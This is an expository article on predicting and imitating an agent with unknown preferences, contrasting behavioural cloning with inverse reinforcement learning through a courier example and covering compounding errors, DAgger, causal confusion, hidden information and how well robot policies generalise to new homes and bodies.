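# Predicting and imitating an agent in new situations when its preferences are unknown

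## Predicting an agent whose preferences are unknown

Researchers in robotics, economics and neuroscience often have records of what an agent did and want to predict what it will do in a new situation, or want a machine to take over its job. The agent is called the *demonstrator*, and each record of its behaviour is a *demonstration*. A *policy model* maps what the demonstrator observes directly to what it does, or to a probability for each action, without representing what it wants. A *utility model* estimates the demonstrator's utility function, which ranks outcomes by number, and predicts that the demonstrator will take the action that leads to the highest-ranked outcome. The two models usually agree in familiar conditions but can disagree badly when conditions change, and the records may not show which is right, because the same actions fit many different preferences.

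A small example shows the difficulty. A courier rides from her depot to the same customer every morning. She can take a bridge (10 minutes, past a café), a ring road (25 minutes, no café) or a back road (30 minutes, past a café). Her utility for a trip is minus the number of minutes it takes, plus *c* if she passes a café, where *c* is the café's value to her in minutes. The routes are then worth −10 + *c*, −25 and −30 + *c*.

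The courier takes the bridge every day because it beats the back road by 20 minutes whatever *c* is, and beats the ring road as long as *c* is above −15. However long her record is, we can infer from it only that any dislike she has of cafés is worth at most 15 minutes to her. When the bridge closes, she takes the ring road if *c* is below 5 and the back road if *c* is above 5. We can't predict which from her record, because she would have taken the bridge every day in either case.

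A policy model fitted to that record gives the bridge a probability of 1 and the other roads 0. If the bridge is removed, rescaling the remaining probabilities means dividing zero by zero. A statistician can avoid this by giving every road a small probability from the start, but the resulting fifty-fifty forecast reflects the statistician's choice rather than evidence about the courier. A utility model can't predict the road either while *c* is unknown, but it reduces the problem to whether *c* is above or below 5, and the answer would be useful for other closures too.

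### States, actions and rewards

Most work on the subject describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by these parts:

- A *state* *s* is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next, such as where the courier is and which roads are open.
- An *action* *a* is one of the things the agent can do there.
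- The *transition law* T(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
- The *reward function* R(s, a) is a number for how much the agent values taking action *a* in state *s*, at that step alone.
- The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps ahead has weight γ to the power *t*.

A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average:

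V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. In tasks with many steps, this value, the discounted sum of rewards, normally serves as the utility function.

In the courier example, each step is one minute. The reward is −1 per minute, plus *c* in the minute when she passes a café, and γ = 1 gives the totals above. The value of *c* at which she switches roads depends on γ. It is 5 when γ = 1, but about 4.7 if she discounts at 0.99 per minute and the café on the back road is 20 minutes out. We can't infer γ from her bridge crossings any better than we can infer *c*.

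*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour, usually with a known transition law, whereas *reinforcement learning* finds a good policy for given rewards. IRL requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent's actions depend on its rewards. The classical assumption is that the agent acts optimally.

### Cloning behaviour and inferring rewards

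Policy models of this kind go back to the late 1980s. Fitting them by supervised learning, with the demonstrator's observations as input and its actions as the correct output, is called *behavioural cloning*. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau described an early related system, a neural network that turned a coarse camera image and a range-finder reading into one of 45 steering directions. It learned from 1,200 simulated road images, with no human driver involved, and then steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a person's driving instead of simulated roads. After about five minutes of training, it could imitate the person's steering at up to 20 miles per hour, including on new stretches of road.

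*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a later experiment in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times on a simulator, which logged about 90,000 control events. A program turned each person's log into decision trees, which then flew the aircraft very smoothly because the program had pruned away the pilots' lapses and corrections. But the trees' rules linked situations to actions and contained no goals, and Bain and Sammut observed that such a clone "can fail entirely" in a situation outside the training data.

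This approach is still in active use. In the preface to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give vision-language-action models as a prominent example of systems that learn to map sensor input directly to action. They also warn that robots at work inevitably meet novel situations.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued for learning an agent's reward function rather than its policy. They wanted to use this to acquire skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They preferred rewards to policies because they considered the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

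The courier example shows why a utility function is more succinct than a policy. With ten roads, any of which may be shut, there are 1,023 combinations that leave at least one road open, and a policy needs an entry for each. Her utility function needs only the number *c*, because a map supplies the rest. The claim about transfer depends on a reward function describing only what the agent wants, whereas a policy also depends on how the agent's world works. When the world changes, part of the policy becomes wrong, and there is no simple way to remove that part. Arora and Doshi report Russell's point that even a small change, such as a different noise level in the transition law, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function stays the same.

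This is a good argument about the demonstrator's true reward function, but it is much less clear that it holds for an inferred one, since many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that gives the courier 1 for taking the bridge and 0 for everything else explains every recorded crossing, but it only restates her policy as a reward and is just as useless once the bridge has closed. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows the same problem in a larger worked example. Using the cloned policy in a new environment could produce quite meaningless behaviour. Planning there with an arbitrary reward function from the *feasible set*, meaning all those that explain the demonstrations, gave a policy that bore little relation to the expert's. The advantage therefore holds only for rewards that capture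 what the demonstrator cares about, and selecting them requires a criterion beyond fit to the demonstrations.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose the courier can take the ring road or the back road, and her employer asks only that she return the way she went out. Returning by the ring road must then earn more than returning by the back road if she went out by the ring road, and less if she went out by the back road. A reward that depends only on where she is and which road she now takes can't do both. Adding the outward road to the state fixes this, but someone has to know that it matters.

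### Four kinds of change

"New situation" covers several different things, and Ng and Russell's argument is stronger for some of them than for others.

**Unfamiliar states.** The firm moves the courier to a depot across town. The roads and her tastes are the same, but nobody has recorded her starting from there. A policy stored as a table has no entry for the new depot. A neural network will always produce some output based on similarity to the inputs it has seen, but its prediction is good only if that similarity reflects what matters for the choice. In Pomerleau's driving tests, a network trained on gently curved simulated roads steered badly when the real road bent sharply. Training on a careful human driver caused a different problem. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the data had no examples of how to get back there, and a small error could lead to worse ones. Pomerleau addressed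 this by shifting each camera image sideways to make 14 extra views, each with a corrected steering direction.

Her utility function is more likely to predict her choices at the new depot, because minutes and cafés mean the same thing there. We need only the new travel times. Arora and Doshi expect that a reward function would only need extending to new states, whereas a policy might have to be discarded. But we can extend the reward function without learning more about her preferences only when the new states contain more or less of things the old ones contained. If the ride from the new depot follows a canal, the record doesn't show how she feels about canals.

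**Altered consequences.** Roadworks lengthen the bridge crossing to 40 minutes. The old policy still predicts with probability 1 that she takes the bridge. This is a worse failure than the one after the closure because nothing about the forecast looks wrong. The old utility function remains valid because it is about minutes and has no term for the bridge itself. It gives the bridge a utility of −40 + *c*, which is lower than the back road's for every *c*, so it rules out the bridge. Which of the other two roads she takes still depends on whether *c* exceeds 5.

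The comparison may seem unfair because the utility model gets a map of the changed roads and the policy model doesn't. *World Action Planner* (2026), a study of robot decision-making, proves a related result about a planner that uses a model of the dynamics and an imitation learner. Over many tasks that share the same dynamics, the planner does better, and the gap remains even if the imitation learner is told the exact transition law. This is because the planner can also score how well any given task has gone, and the imitation learner can't. Similarly, a full table of travel times doesn't settle whether the courier thinks a café is worth five minutes. But the theorem assumes that the score is given, and in the robot system a vision-language model supplies it by judging success from the last camera frame. The result therefore shows how much a trustworthy score helps, but not whether one can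 be inferred from behaviour. In the same analysis, imitation does better when there are few tasks and a large state space.

**Added or removed options.** If the ring road closes, the old policy still works, because the courier never used that road and removing an inferior option doesn't change the choice of an agent that picks the best one. If the bridge closes, the policy model can't predict what she will do instead. Now suppose a ferry opens that takes 5 minutes and passes no café. It is worth −5, compared with −10 + *c* for the bridge, so she switches if *c* is below 5. A policy model with three outputs, one per road, can't predict this switch because it can't represent the ferry. The utility function can predict her choice after an option is removed or added, as long as it already assigns values to the features of any new option.

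Early driving and flying systems had this problem. At a fork in the road, Pomerleau's network could produce two very different steering directions, one for each branch, and waver between them. It had learned to follow roads but had no preferred destination. Pomerleau proposed adding a separate component with a map and a route. Bain and Sammut describe CHURPS, a method by Stirling that handles control failures by building control rules around goals. An expert estimates how strongly each control affects each goal variable, and a program works out in advance which control to use when others fail. Its controllers flew the simulator more smoothly and robustly than plain clones, but they required much more work from the expert, who had to replace "turn left" with target ranges for roll, pitch, airspeed and climb. Because people specified the goals, the system did not have to infer them.

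**Different information.** Suppose the bridge closes overnight and no notice reaches the depot. A utility model that plans with the true state of the roads predicts that the courier will take the ring road or the back road. She rides to the bridge instead, as the old policy predicts, because everything she can see is the same as yesterday. The utility function is still correct, but it predicts her behavior only when combined with what she believes. If she then gets a phone that reports closures, the old policy has no input for its messages. The utility function can be used again, provided someone also models how she reads and trusts those messages.

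*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) splits behaviour into two stages, forming beliefs from observations and choosing actions from beliefs, and allows for faults in both. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that agents know the structure of their task but may be wrong about its parameters, which makes it possible to infer their beliefs. Its test case is a neuroscience task in which simulated agents catch fireflies in virtual reality.

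In robotics, a new situation may differ only in the robot's sensors. *Reward as Observation* (2026) reports that typical learned policies need complete retraining when two environments share the same states, actions, transition law and reward function but have entirely different observations. It instead uses a policy based on reward as a teacher for the new environment. Across three environments, such policies reached 66% to 95% of the performance of policies based on the underlying state. This gives some support to the idea that reward carries over when observations don't, but the reward function was the same in both environments and didn't have to be inferred from a demonstrator.

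### Three purposes

How much of this a modeller has to get right depends on what the model is for. Predicting the agent requires the least, doing its task as well as it does requires more, and serving its preferences better than it does requires the most.

A correct prediction matches what the agent does, including its mistakes. Arora and Doshi list predicting taxi routes, pedestrian movements and patrol rounds among the applications. A natural score is the percentage of recorded choices that the model reproduces. A policy model can score well without representing the agent's preferences, as long as conditions stay familiar.

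When the learner performs the task itself, what matters is how good the results are by the demonstrator's standards. Arora and Doshi call the corresponding score *inverse learning error*. It is the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, both measured with the true reward function. A learner whose actions differ from the demonstrator's but are equally good has zero error despite a poor match. A learner can also match the demonstrator in every action but one and still fail, if the task depends on that action. Inverse learning error is a more sensible measure than how closely the actions match, but computing it requires the true reward function, so it is mostly limited to experiments where the researcher built the demonstrator.

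An agent can do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the demonstrator's preferences. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and gave an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers the weights. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) likewise notes that when the aim is to imitate, the inferred preferences need not be the real ones. In the courier example, a substitute who takes the bridge spends the same minutes and passes the same café as the courier, so the trip is worth the same whatever *c* is. But when the bridge is closed, no open road both takes 10 minutes and passes a café, so the substitute needs to know *c* to trade one against the other.

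Acting for someone in a series of new tasks is even harder. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a machine that does this and receives a demonstration each time its choice is worse than what the person would have done. The aim is to keep the number of such cases small. The person's own choice is still the standard, and doing better than the person requires separating what they want from the mistakes they make.

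Suppose the courier's *c* is 10, but she believes that the café on the back road shut down last year. When the bridge closes, she takes the ring road, worth −25 to her, although the back road would have been worth −20. An observer who assumes that she knows the roads concludes that *c* is below 5. That conclusion predicts her route correctly on the following days, but a route planner built on it would keep sending her the wrong way. Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning is good at accuracy on what it can observe, but is less able to establish whether a model's unobserved quantities are right. A utility function is always unobserved, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* finds that even very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Watching the courier take the ring road on more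 mornings would not expose the mistake, because a low *c* and a false belief about the café predict the same route until somebody tells her that the café is open.

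## Fitting a policy model and measuring where it fails

In behavioural cloning, researchers usually fit the policy model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable.

### Maximum likelihood, step by step

Suppose we have *n* demonstrations, each lasting *H* steps. *H* is called the *horizon*. If the demonstrator follows a policy π, the probability of one recorded run is

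P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The starting probability and the transition terms are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect which candidate fits best and we can drop them. That leaves the *logarithmic loss*, added up over all recorded steps:

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s)

The policy with the lowest loss is the maximum-likelihood fit. In practice the work goes like this:

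1. Choose a class of candidate policies, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights.
2. Pair each recorded observation with the action that followed it.
3. Adjust the weights in small steps that lower the loss.
4. Stop when the loss on some records kept out of the fitting no longer falls.
5. To use the model, feed it the current observation and take the most probable action, or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

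If the policy is a table with one row per state, the fit is the observed frequencies. A demonstrator who turned left on 30 of 40 visits to a junction gets a probability of 0.75 for turning left there. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, minimising the squared error gives the same answer as maximum likelihood, provided the deviations follow a normal distribution of fixed width. Large robot models use the same objective. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes training that maximises the log-probability of a short sequence of actions, given camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words.

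Because the transition law drops out, fitting the model doesn't require knowing how the world responds to actions. This makes cloning easy to apply, but it also leaves the fitted policy with no information about the consequences of actions to use if those consequences change.

### How errors accumulate

A model can imitate well on recorded states and still do badly when it acts, because its actions affect what it observes next. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, independent of the other steps. Over 100 steps, its chance of making at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An error may put it in a state that the demonstrator never visited, where the 1% error rate no longer applies.

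The number of bad steps in a run depends on whether the model recovers from its errors. At an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step run contains one bad step on average if the model recovers immediately and 37 if it never recovers. At an error rate of 0.1%, a model that never recovers averages 4.9 bad steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps.

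Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general form of this result. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let C(π) be the expected cost of a whole run, and let ε be the error rate on the demonstrator's own states. Then

C(learner) ≤ C(demonstrator) + H²ε

The bound contains H² because the policy can make an error at any of H steps, and a single error can spoil up to H steps. In some problems the extra cost does grow this fast. With ε = 1% and H = 100, the bound is 100, the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

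All this applies to a model that acts, or that forecasts a whole run from its starting point. If a model predicts only a driver's next turn, errors don't accumulate, because each prediction starts from the car's actual position.

### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the demonstrator's answers in the states that the learner reaches:

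1. Fit a policy to ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let this policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and fit a new policy.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that performs best in trial runs.

The bound then becomes

C(learner) ≤ C(demonstrator) + uHε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. To see why the bound is linear in H, imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first few steps and then hands over to the demonstrator. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the learner errs at that step, and the difference is at most *u*. It takes H such moves to turn the demonstrator's run into the learner's,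 and each adds *u*ε on average.

If the demonstrator can recover from any slip with a loss of 3 units of reward, then a 1% error rate over 100 steps reduces total reward by at most about 3 units. If slips are irreversible, *u* can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee requires the learner to be able to achieve a low error at the states it visits, and doesn't promise good performance from a finite amount of data.

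Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a linear controller that steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Plain cloning of a human player didn't improve with more laps of data, because the player's laps were similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger and one lap of data per round, after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching them. The player trained with DAgger learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units of stages about 4,250 units long.

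DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available to answer, so someone who has only old logs can't use it. Even an available demonstrator can find it hard to give good corrections because, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes, constant switching between the policy's actions and the person's makes the system oscillate. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person decides when to switch, taking over when the situation looks unsafe and handing back control afterwards. Two decades before DAgger, Pomerleau had achieved the same purpose with less human effort by shifting camera images sideways and computing the corrections instead of asking a person for them.

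### When corrections are worth the trouble

The quadratic bound was long the standard argument for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap between plain cloning and DAgger is smaller than people had thought. The older argument starts from a given error rate per step, whereas theirs starts from a given number of demonstrations. The logarithmic loss fits the probability of the run as a whole. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same state, the chance that the learner deviates anywhere in a run is then at most of the order of log|Π| / *n*, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the run doesn't appear. The value lost relative to the demonstrator is at most of the order of

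(largest possible total reward) × log|Π| / *n*

If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the horizon has no effect. If every step can earn up to 1, the largest total is H and the loss grows linearly, as with DAgger. This is consistent with the 63% calculation because longer demonstrations contain more information, so the same number of them can achieve a lower error rate per step. Foster and colleagues found that the loss didn't grow with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game Beam Rider.

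They also showed that no interactive method can improve on this without further assumptions. But the result holds only if the candidates include the demonstrator's actual policy and the same rule applies at every step of the run. The quadratic growth returns if the learner has to fit a separate rule for each step and, in general, if the demonstrator acts partly at random and earns rewards at every step. The learner must also act in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so the result covers longer runs in a familiar environment but not moves to a new one.

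A policy that imitates continuous actions, such as steering angles, always makes small errors that it could avoid if it only had to choose between left and right. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves.

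The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and there are too few records to tell which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the demonstrator poorly. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well will destabilise one of them, and small errors will then compound. In a simulation of such a system, plain cloning ended up doing worse than sending no commands.

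The result holds for any method that learns from the records alone, and Simchowitz and colleagues explicitly include inverse reinforcement learning. Inferring a reward function therefore doesn't avoid the problem unless the learner also knows the dynamics or can try things out. The result describes a worst case, though, and the simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions. Certain design choices also avoid the exponential growth in errors. One is *action chunking*, in which the robot commits to a sequence of several actions before looking again. In the simulation, chunks of 4 or 8 actions reduced the errors. Another is to collect demonstrations that spread out around the usual path, which allows plain cloning to work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both, on the grounds that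 changing the learning algorithm alone can't remove the exponential growth.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator that follows a good policy but takes a random action with probability η at each step. The learner should do as well as the demonstrator would without the random actions. The number of demonstrations needed to learn this from records alone grows exponentially with the horizon H, roughly as (1 − η)⁻ᴴ. With random actions on 5% of steps and a horizon of 100, that is a factor of about 170. Only 0.6% of such runs have no random actions, so the records seldom show the states that a faultless demonstrator would reach late in a run.

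If the learner can ask the same fallible demonstrator about states the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only with the square of the horizon. In one experiment, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7. The interactive method clearly beat cloning when the demonstrator was corrupted 20% of the time, but the two performed about equally with a clean demonstrator. This result matters only to someone who wants to improve on the demonstrator rather than predict it.

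**A learner too simple for the demonstrator's policy.** A demonstrator may have habits that don't affect the result, and a small network may be unable to represent them. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that can query the demonstrator can ignore these habits. It needs to represent only the total reward each action leads to under the demonstrator's policy. The paper also proves that this requires interaction, because without it the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. In the experiments, the advantage over both cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. The resulting policy earns a similar reward but may act differently, so it can replace the demonstrator but does not reliably predict what the demonstrator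 would do.

### Cues that accompany actions without causing them

Giving a cloned policy more information can make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians. But the light predicts braking very well in the records, so a network that can see it can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, that network never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied.

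Adding the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs reproduced the effect in five standard control tasks and games. Networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra input was better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in held-out records but played worse.

They also reprint results from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two identical networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of them also received the car's past positions:

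| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out records (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy on held-out records would have picked the one that crashed nearly twice as often. The collision counts varied widely, but that one did worse on every measure of actual driving. Past positions contain useful information, such as speed, but they also largely reveal the previous action, and drivers mostly repeat what they did a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this special case the copycat problem.

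A misleading cue is harmless as long as the process that produced it stays the same. For example, a passenger can use the brake light to tell whether the driver is braking. But a model that relies on the light will make mistakes when it drives the car itself or when the bulb burns out. To be safe in those cases, it has to capture what the driver would do if someone else switched the light on or off.

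De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train one network that can work with any of the 2ᵏ subsets of its *k* inputs, and then to find the right subset by experiment. They either let the candidate policies act and compared their total rewards, or asked the demonstrator about states where the candidates disagreed. On two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. Asking the demonstrator also worked on those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it was ineffective on the Atari games. The version based on trial runs needs a score for each run, which a record of behaviour doesn't contain.

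Robots face the same problem with ordinary objects. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl, and the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for relevant inputs into a modern robot policy, which then generalised better than the standard version. The policy's image representation has 153,600 numbers, too many to try every subset. With all inputs switched on, the policy succeeded only 2% of the time, although the paper suggests that this was partly because the network had little training in that condition.

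### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

Sometimes the true cause of an action is missing from the records. Suppose a warehouse worker hears over a headset whether today's parts are in the left or right bin, and takes 100 parts from that bin. The learner has only the camera images and a record of its own last pick.

In the worker's records, each pick after the first is from the same bin as the one before, so a cloned model learns to repeat the previous pick. On held-out records it has to guess the first pick and gets the other 99 right, so its accuracy is 99.5%. When the model does the job itself, its first guess is wrong half the time and it then repeats the mistake 99 times, so on average half of its picks are wrong. An empty bin could reveal the mistake, but the worker never reached into one, so the records don't show what to do next. With DAgger, the worker would look at the empty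 bin and answer "the other one". The model would then make at most one wrong pick per run, and an average of half a wrong pick instead of 50.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, 2022) proves a general version of this. Methods that learn only from the demonstrator's runs treat the learner's own past actions as evidence about the hidden fact, as if the demonstrator had chosen them. Methods that learn from the learner's own runs can correct a bad start. In several continuous control tasks, the first kind of method did worse with access to the history than without it, while the second kind used the history to work out the hidden fact.

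*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared different demonstrators on a planning problem where future arrivals are uncertain. DAgger brought a meaningful improvement mainly when the demonstrator had full information about the future, and helped only marginally with the two demonstrators that lacked this information. The demonstrator in the Mario experiment was also well informed, as a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which may explain part of DAgger's success there.

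Corrections can't help if nothing the learner observes ever reveals the hidden fact. As *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) explains, two situations may look identical to the learner but require different actions. The demonstrator's answers then conflict, and the fitted model can at best mix them. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a learner that has only video and imitates a driver who reacts to car horns. Whether any policy using only the video can match the driver's performance depends on what influences what, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, present a test that decides this from a diagram of those influences. When exact imitation is impossible, it may be better to find out the hidden fact before acting,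 but that is a problem of decision-making under uncertainty rather than fitting.

### What more demonstrations can repair

With enough records, a sufficiently flexible cloned model converges on the demonstrator's choice probabilities in every state the demonstrator visits. More data from the old setting can therefore fill gaps in coverage, as long as the missing states sometimes occur there. A situation that comes up in one run out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000 runs, and a 0.7% chance of being absent from a set of 5,000. More data doesn't add states that never come up in the old setting, which is why extra laps by a good driver didn't help the kart.

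Collecting more data from the old situation doesn't help when the consequences of an action change. Suppose a cook leaves a sauce for two minutes on a gas hob, and we want a model for an induction hob, where the sauce burns after one minute. Each extra record from the gas hob makes the model more confident in the wrong answer of two minutes. Extra records also don't help with a new option, such as a pan with a timer, because the cook never had the chance to choose it.

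If the records instead come from many hobs, and the model's observations show which one is in use, a new hob is another unfamiliar state, possibly similar to several old ones. Varied demonstrations can therefore turn a change in consequences into a gap in coverage. How well this works in practice has to be tested, and most of the evidence so far comes from robots.

### How far broadly trained robot policies generalise

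*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) collected demonstrations in up to 32 environments and tested the resulting policies in 8 others. Success in the new environments rose steadily with the number of training environments.

Black and colleagues then trained a policy, π0.5, to work in whole homes. It learned from about 400 hours of household work by mobile robots in about 100 homes, and from much more data from other robots and the web. In tests in three real homes that were not in the training data, it consistently succeeded at tasks such as putting dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket.

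Their most informative experiment varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training examples the same. Performance in unseen mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. On these tasks, the model trained in 104 other locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes themselves. Without the variety of the other training data, even a model trained directly on the test homes did significantly worse. Training in more locations also improved the model's handling of unfamiliar kinds of object, but more slowly than its handling of new examples of familiar kinds.

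*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor model generalised more widely. The model folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which the training data contained no laundry folding, and did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coached it through the steps. The training data included failures and clumsy attempts, labelled with speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time the user can request a fast, high-quality performance without mistakes. This method can get better-than-average behaviour from demonstrations of mixed quality without inferring a reward function, but people had to judge the quality.

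The same command moves different robot bodies differently, so changing the body changes the consequences of actions. *OmniAct* (2026) trains a single policy for a wide range of bodies and tests it in simulation on bodies held out from training. The policy succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 episodes, 5.1 percentage points more than the next best method. On the tasks that both attempted, it succeeded 64.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra given the same number of steps. A cloned policy can therefore cope with changed consequences when its training has varied them, although this one still failed in more than a third of the episodes.

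These results count against the strong claim in *Beyond Mimicry* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues, 2026) that current imitation learners are "sophisticated memorisation machines" that fail whenever conditions vary. That description fits policies trained on one task in one place much better than it fits π0.5. But robustness is still uneven. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that general-purpose robot policies are usually more sensitive to a moved camera or a different starting position than to changes in lighting or background. In nearly all of these tests, a person also tells the robot what to do, so the tests measure whether it can still put the dishes in the sink in a new kitchen, but not whether it can tell that this household prefers them in the dishwasher.

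### Testing on held-out environments

The usual test sets aside a random sample of records and measures the error on those. It would have missed most of the failures above. Two camera frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost the same, so a random split puts near-copies of the test records into the training data. The brake light is also an equally good predictor in the training and test data. A better test holds out whole environments from the training data.

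Suppose we have 200 demonstrations from 20 homes, 10 from each, and want a model for homes in general.

1. Set aside all 50 demonstrations from 5 of the homes.
2. From each of the other 15 homes, set aside 2 complete demonstrations, 30 in all.
3. Fit the model to the remaining 120.
4. Measure the error rate on the 30 demonstrations from familiar homes, and separately on the 50 from new homes.
5. Repeat with a different 5 homes held out, until each home has had its turn.

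The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of homes. Fifty demonstrations from 5 homes are closer to 5 independent observations than to 50, which is why the last step is needed. In other settings, the right unit is whatever will be new when the model is used, such as a road network, a robot body or a demonstrator.

Error rates of 4% in familiar homes and 5% in new ones suggest that the model transfers well to homes of this kind. If both rates are 25%, the model is failing even where it has data, perhaps because it is too simple or because the demonstrator uses information that the model isn't given. If the rate is 4% in familiar homes and 25% in new ones, either the model lacks data on homes like the new ones or those homes are simply harder. Black and colleagues' control can separate these explanations by training a second model on the same total amount of data, including some demonstrations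 from the held-out homes, and testing it on the other demonstrations from those homes. If its error is also near 25%, the homes are harder, but if it drops to 4%, the first model lacked data on them.

A model that will act should also be tested by having it act in both kinds of home and scoring the results, since Wang and colleagues' driving networks ranked in the opposite order on prediction and on driving. Simulation makes such tests practical. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) evaluate 30 robot policies on 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. Some of the simulated tasks vary the lighting, background and target objects and add up to 25 irrelevant items to the table. But they note that simulation can't fully reproduce contact between objects or errors in the robot's movements, so some real trials remain necessary. *X2Real* (2026) also treats simulation as a complement to real tests,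 and argues that an average success rate over a few fixed tasks isn't enough to evaluate a general-purpose policy.

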